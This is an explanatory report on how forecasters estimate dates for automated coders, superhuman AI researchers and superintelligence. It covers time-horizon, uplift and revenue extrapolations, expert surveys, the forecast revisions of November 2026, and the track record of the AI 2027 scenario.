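Forecasters have to weigh these limits against recent trends to estimate dates. Many extend a single measure, such as time horizons, uplift or company revenue, until it reaches the level they think a milestone requires. Others ask a panel of people for probabilities. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, extends all three measures and publishes most of its assumptions, so outsiders can see which assumptions affect its dates most.

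### From a trend to a date

For a long time, the group's main milestone was the "automated coder", an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The first version of the group's model extrapolated the growth of METR's time horizon until it was long enough for an automated coder. That requires guessing how long the horizon must be and whether its doubling time stays constant or keeps shrinking.

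Suppose agents have a horizon of 16 hours, and the next doubling takes four months. The table shows how long they would take to reach longer horizons if every doubling took four months (exponential growth) and if each took 10% less time than the last (superexponential growth).

| Horizon an automated coder needs | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 14 months | 12 months |
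| One working year (2,000 hours) | 28 months | 21 months |
| 100 working years | 54 months | 30 months |
| No limit | Never | 40 months |

The choice between exponential and superexponential growth hardly matters if an automated coder needs only a month-long time horizon. If it must handle projects of any length, the choice determines whether the milestone is ever reached. The main criticism of the superexponential version is that METR's results so far don't show doubling times continuing to shrink.

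The usual reply is that people have no fixed limit on how long a project they can complete, so steady doubling would never produce an agent that fully matches them. That argument supports some eventual speed-up in the growth of horizons, but does not show when it starts. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) acknowledges that people strongly disagree about this, that the choice can lead to vastly different predictions, and that there may be no finite horizon that corresponds to an automated coder. It therefore gives most weight to a different measure, the uplift that AI gives programmers at the leading companies.

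An uplift of 1 means no help, so the simple version of this method extrapolates "uplift minus 1" at a constant doubling time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the project, estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Each of the other rows below changes one of his assumptions.

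| Assumption changed | Doublings needed | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| Uplift is already 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Uplift is only 1.04 | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |
| An automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | 5.0 | September 2028 |

Making each doubling 10% shorter than the last, as in the earlier example, brings the date forward by only about three months, so the method is much less sensitive to the choice between exponential and superexponential growth. But it depends heavily on the current uplift, which nobody has measured well. The 1.04 figure comes from METR's follow-up trial with developers, and Kokotajlo treats it as roughly a lower bound. The figure of 4 comes from Anthropic's staff survey in April.

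The doubling time is also based partly on Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The AI Futures Project argues that if respondents exaggerate consistently, the growth rate would not change much. But the first figure was a median among heavy users of Claude Code, and the second was a geometric mean from a later survey, so some of the rise may come from the change in method.

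The third method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the forecasters guess what revenue a company with an automated coder would have. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and how much computing power a company uses to serve customers.

All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be slightly more confident. This agreement is weak support because the same few people chose the assumptions for each method. They tried to choose them before looking at the results, but acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Eli Lifland, another member of the group, had seen the simple uplift model's results before choosing his own figures.

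### What a panel expected

In August 2025, METR (2025) published a pilot survey run with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight people with experience of forecasting AI and ten "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in general forecasting) estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029.

The survey measured progress by growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Progress counted as three times as fast if effective compute grew by as large a factor in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

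The AI forecasters gave a threefold acceleration a median chance of 20%, and the superforecasters gave it 8%. When told to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, they gave medians of 20.5% and 18%. AI beating people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, a benchmark of research engineering, would have given them little new information, since many already expected it by 2027. The AI forecasters thought the acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

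The groups disagreed far more about the consequences. The survey asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a halving or doubling of world energy use within a year. The AI forecasters' median was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when forecasters assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Superforecasters pointed to physical barriers and human intervention, whereas the AI forecasters generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived.

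The survey is only suggestive, because it had 18 participants and some of them disagreed by several orders of magnitude. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) nevertheless cites it as evidence that experts disagree about how much automated research would speed up progress. The survey's threefold threshold cannot be compared directly with METR's later finding of a doubling at Anthropic, because METR measured against the already faster progress of 2024 and 2025.

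### How forecasts changed in November 2026

Several forecasters brought their dates forward after METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. The day after it was published, she argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that a doubled pace of progress implies a much larger gain in researchers' productivity.

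Cotra's argument has three steps. First, models improve through both computing power and software. If software normally supplies between half and two-thirds of the progress, it has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace by itself. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty. Second, better software requires experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and experiments do not increase, labour has to grow by the square of the software speed-up, a factor of 4 to 9. Third, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour. Cotra roughly estimates that labour has to increase tenfold in total.

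She notes that this is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in polls. But the agreement could easily be a coincidence, because her method magnifies any error in METR's estimate. If software normally supplies half of progress, the first two steps turn METR's range of 1.3 to 3 into a labour uplift of 2.6 to 25.

A tenfold uplift would still change the forecasts a great deal. In Kokotajlo's simple model from August, that uplift is only about one doubling short of an automated coder. Cotra concludes that a naive extrapolation, in which each gain in AI speeds up the next, leads to superintelligence within a year. This assumes that neither a shortage of experiments nor the growing difficulty of research stops the gains from compounding. According to Cotra, Anthropic's share-offering documents said that the company "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration,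 which requires the pace of development to double, plausibly because of AI.

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast five days after METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it estimated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, close to the factor of about 1.6 calculated earlier. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, which was the most aggressive.

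The update focuses on a "superhuman AI researcher". A company with one would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The group used several methods to estimate when it would arrive:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
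| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the full model's simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method gives the earliest date and deserves the most caution. It keeps only the rare simulations that matched METR's result, so it relies on a model that had just failed badly. The group did not reach strong conclusions about why the model had failed. When the group also required the simulations to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later. The research-judgement method is more informative, because it gives a date of 2027 even if progress gets no faster.

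All the forecasters in the group now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to Zvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time*. Zvi puts the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

### Different events, different dates

Forecasts that sound alike often concern different events. In *Automating AI Research*, published in May 2026, well before METR's assessment, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no people involved. His forecast is about what a system could do, so it could come true even if companies kept people in charge.

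Clark bases his forecast on rapid gains across many public benchmarks. On CORE-Bench, in which agents reproduce the results of published papers from their code, the best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On another test, in which agents trained small models to do better on benchmarks, the best agents scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for models that human researchers had trained. Like Anthropic, Clark thinks AI may not need radical new ideas, because most progress comes from engineering. But the papers rejected in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment suggest research judgement lags behind the skills these benchmarks measure.

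OpenAI has a target, rather than a forecast, for March 2028. According to The Indian Express, the company aims to build an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. A system that still works under human direction could meet that target, which makes it a much lower standard than Clark's.

Paul Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and previously led safety work at the US government's AI agency. In his lecture series *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he argued that much faster gains in capability are likely within a year or two. Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* quotes Patel's summary of Christiano's view: if development does not slow, there is a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will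 exist within a year.

Patel also changed his mind. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) he expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Two weeks later, he hosted a debate between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil of Mechanize, which he summarised in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%.

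| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano, as Patel summarises him | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | About 33% within a year |
| Clark | AI that could build its successor without people | At least 60% by the end of 2028 |
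| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion that surpasses every human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same event | About 20% before 2029 |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

These forecasts are not independent. The November updates rely heavily on one redacted assessment of one company. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the people most worried about such risks form a small circle; Cotra and Christiano, for instance, are married to each other. Agreement among forecasts from this circle therefore counts for less than agreement among people with separate evidence. A review from April, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), also warns that more automation may be needed just to maintain the current pace.

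### How AI 2027 has done so far

The best-known forecast to test is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a detailed scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were later. In *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028, and suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

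In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, graded its predictions for 2025. They estimated that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). At that rate, the move from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By August, with more data and some changes of method, they had raised their estimate to 70–90%. They thought the scenario had been right about coding automation in early 2026 but wrong about China, which does not seem to have merged its AI projects into one national effort.

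An average like this can hide a large miss. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the forecasters' own estimate, uplift was only 17% of what the scenario predicted for that date. It argued that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which are weak evidence of what AI can do in the real world. The scenario's side replied that the leading companies' revenue, then at 80% of the prediction, had since overtaken it.

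After METR's assessment, the group calculated that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Within a year, one of the scenario's weakest predictions had apparently become too cautious. AI's help with research may have grown that quickly, but the two comparisons also use different evidence, since the earlier one relied on the authors' estimates of uplift and the later one on a single company's benchmark trend.

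The group's dates have also moved in both directions. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was late 2029. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought it forward to mid-2028. Lifland's forecasts illustrate how hard these dates are to judge. An earlier model had put a superhuman coder in December 2028, but he trusted his own guess of 2030. In August he wrote that 2030 looked more accurate, and three months later he expected an even more capable system in 2027.

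### Other predictions, too fast and too slow

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. At the start of 2025, he saw reasonably compelling arguments that the time horizon might reach eight hours by that August. GPT-5's was about three and a half hours. Later, Opus 4.5, the coding version of GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 all exceeded his expectations, as he explained in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*.

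According to Zvi, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3. METR's central estimate implies a factor of at least 1.6, so his forecast was probably much too low, though its upper end matches the bottom of METR's range. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he also gave Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 about a 6% chance of coming true. He had to supply a precise definition because the company's wording was too loose to test.

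Clark's essay also mentions a forecast by Cotra, who thought it not unreasonable to expect time horizons of about 100 hours by the end of 2026. The latest reported horizon is about a working week, for models that include GPT-6 Astra from September. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they will reach 100 hours early in 2027, so she may have been only slightly too optimistic.

Todd scored predictions from a wider range of people over 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, but AI experts underestimated it too. For the most part, only company heads were too optimistic, and only slightly. Readers who expected the company heads' six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done fairly well. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 were also too slow.

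This record is a reason to take forecasts of short timelines more seriously, but it covers one period of unusually fast progress. A forecaster who always predicts rapid change will do well in such a period and badly in a slowdown. Accuracy also depends on what is being forecast. Naam considers many of the same forecasters' predictions remarkably accurate, but he extends his criticism of time-horizon extrapolations to *AI 2027*.

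Some of the new forecasts may never get a fair test. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, but several of its members are calling for a pause. If companies or governments agree to one and no superhuman AI researcher appears in 2027, that would be weak evidence that the forecast was wrong.
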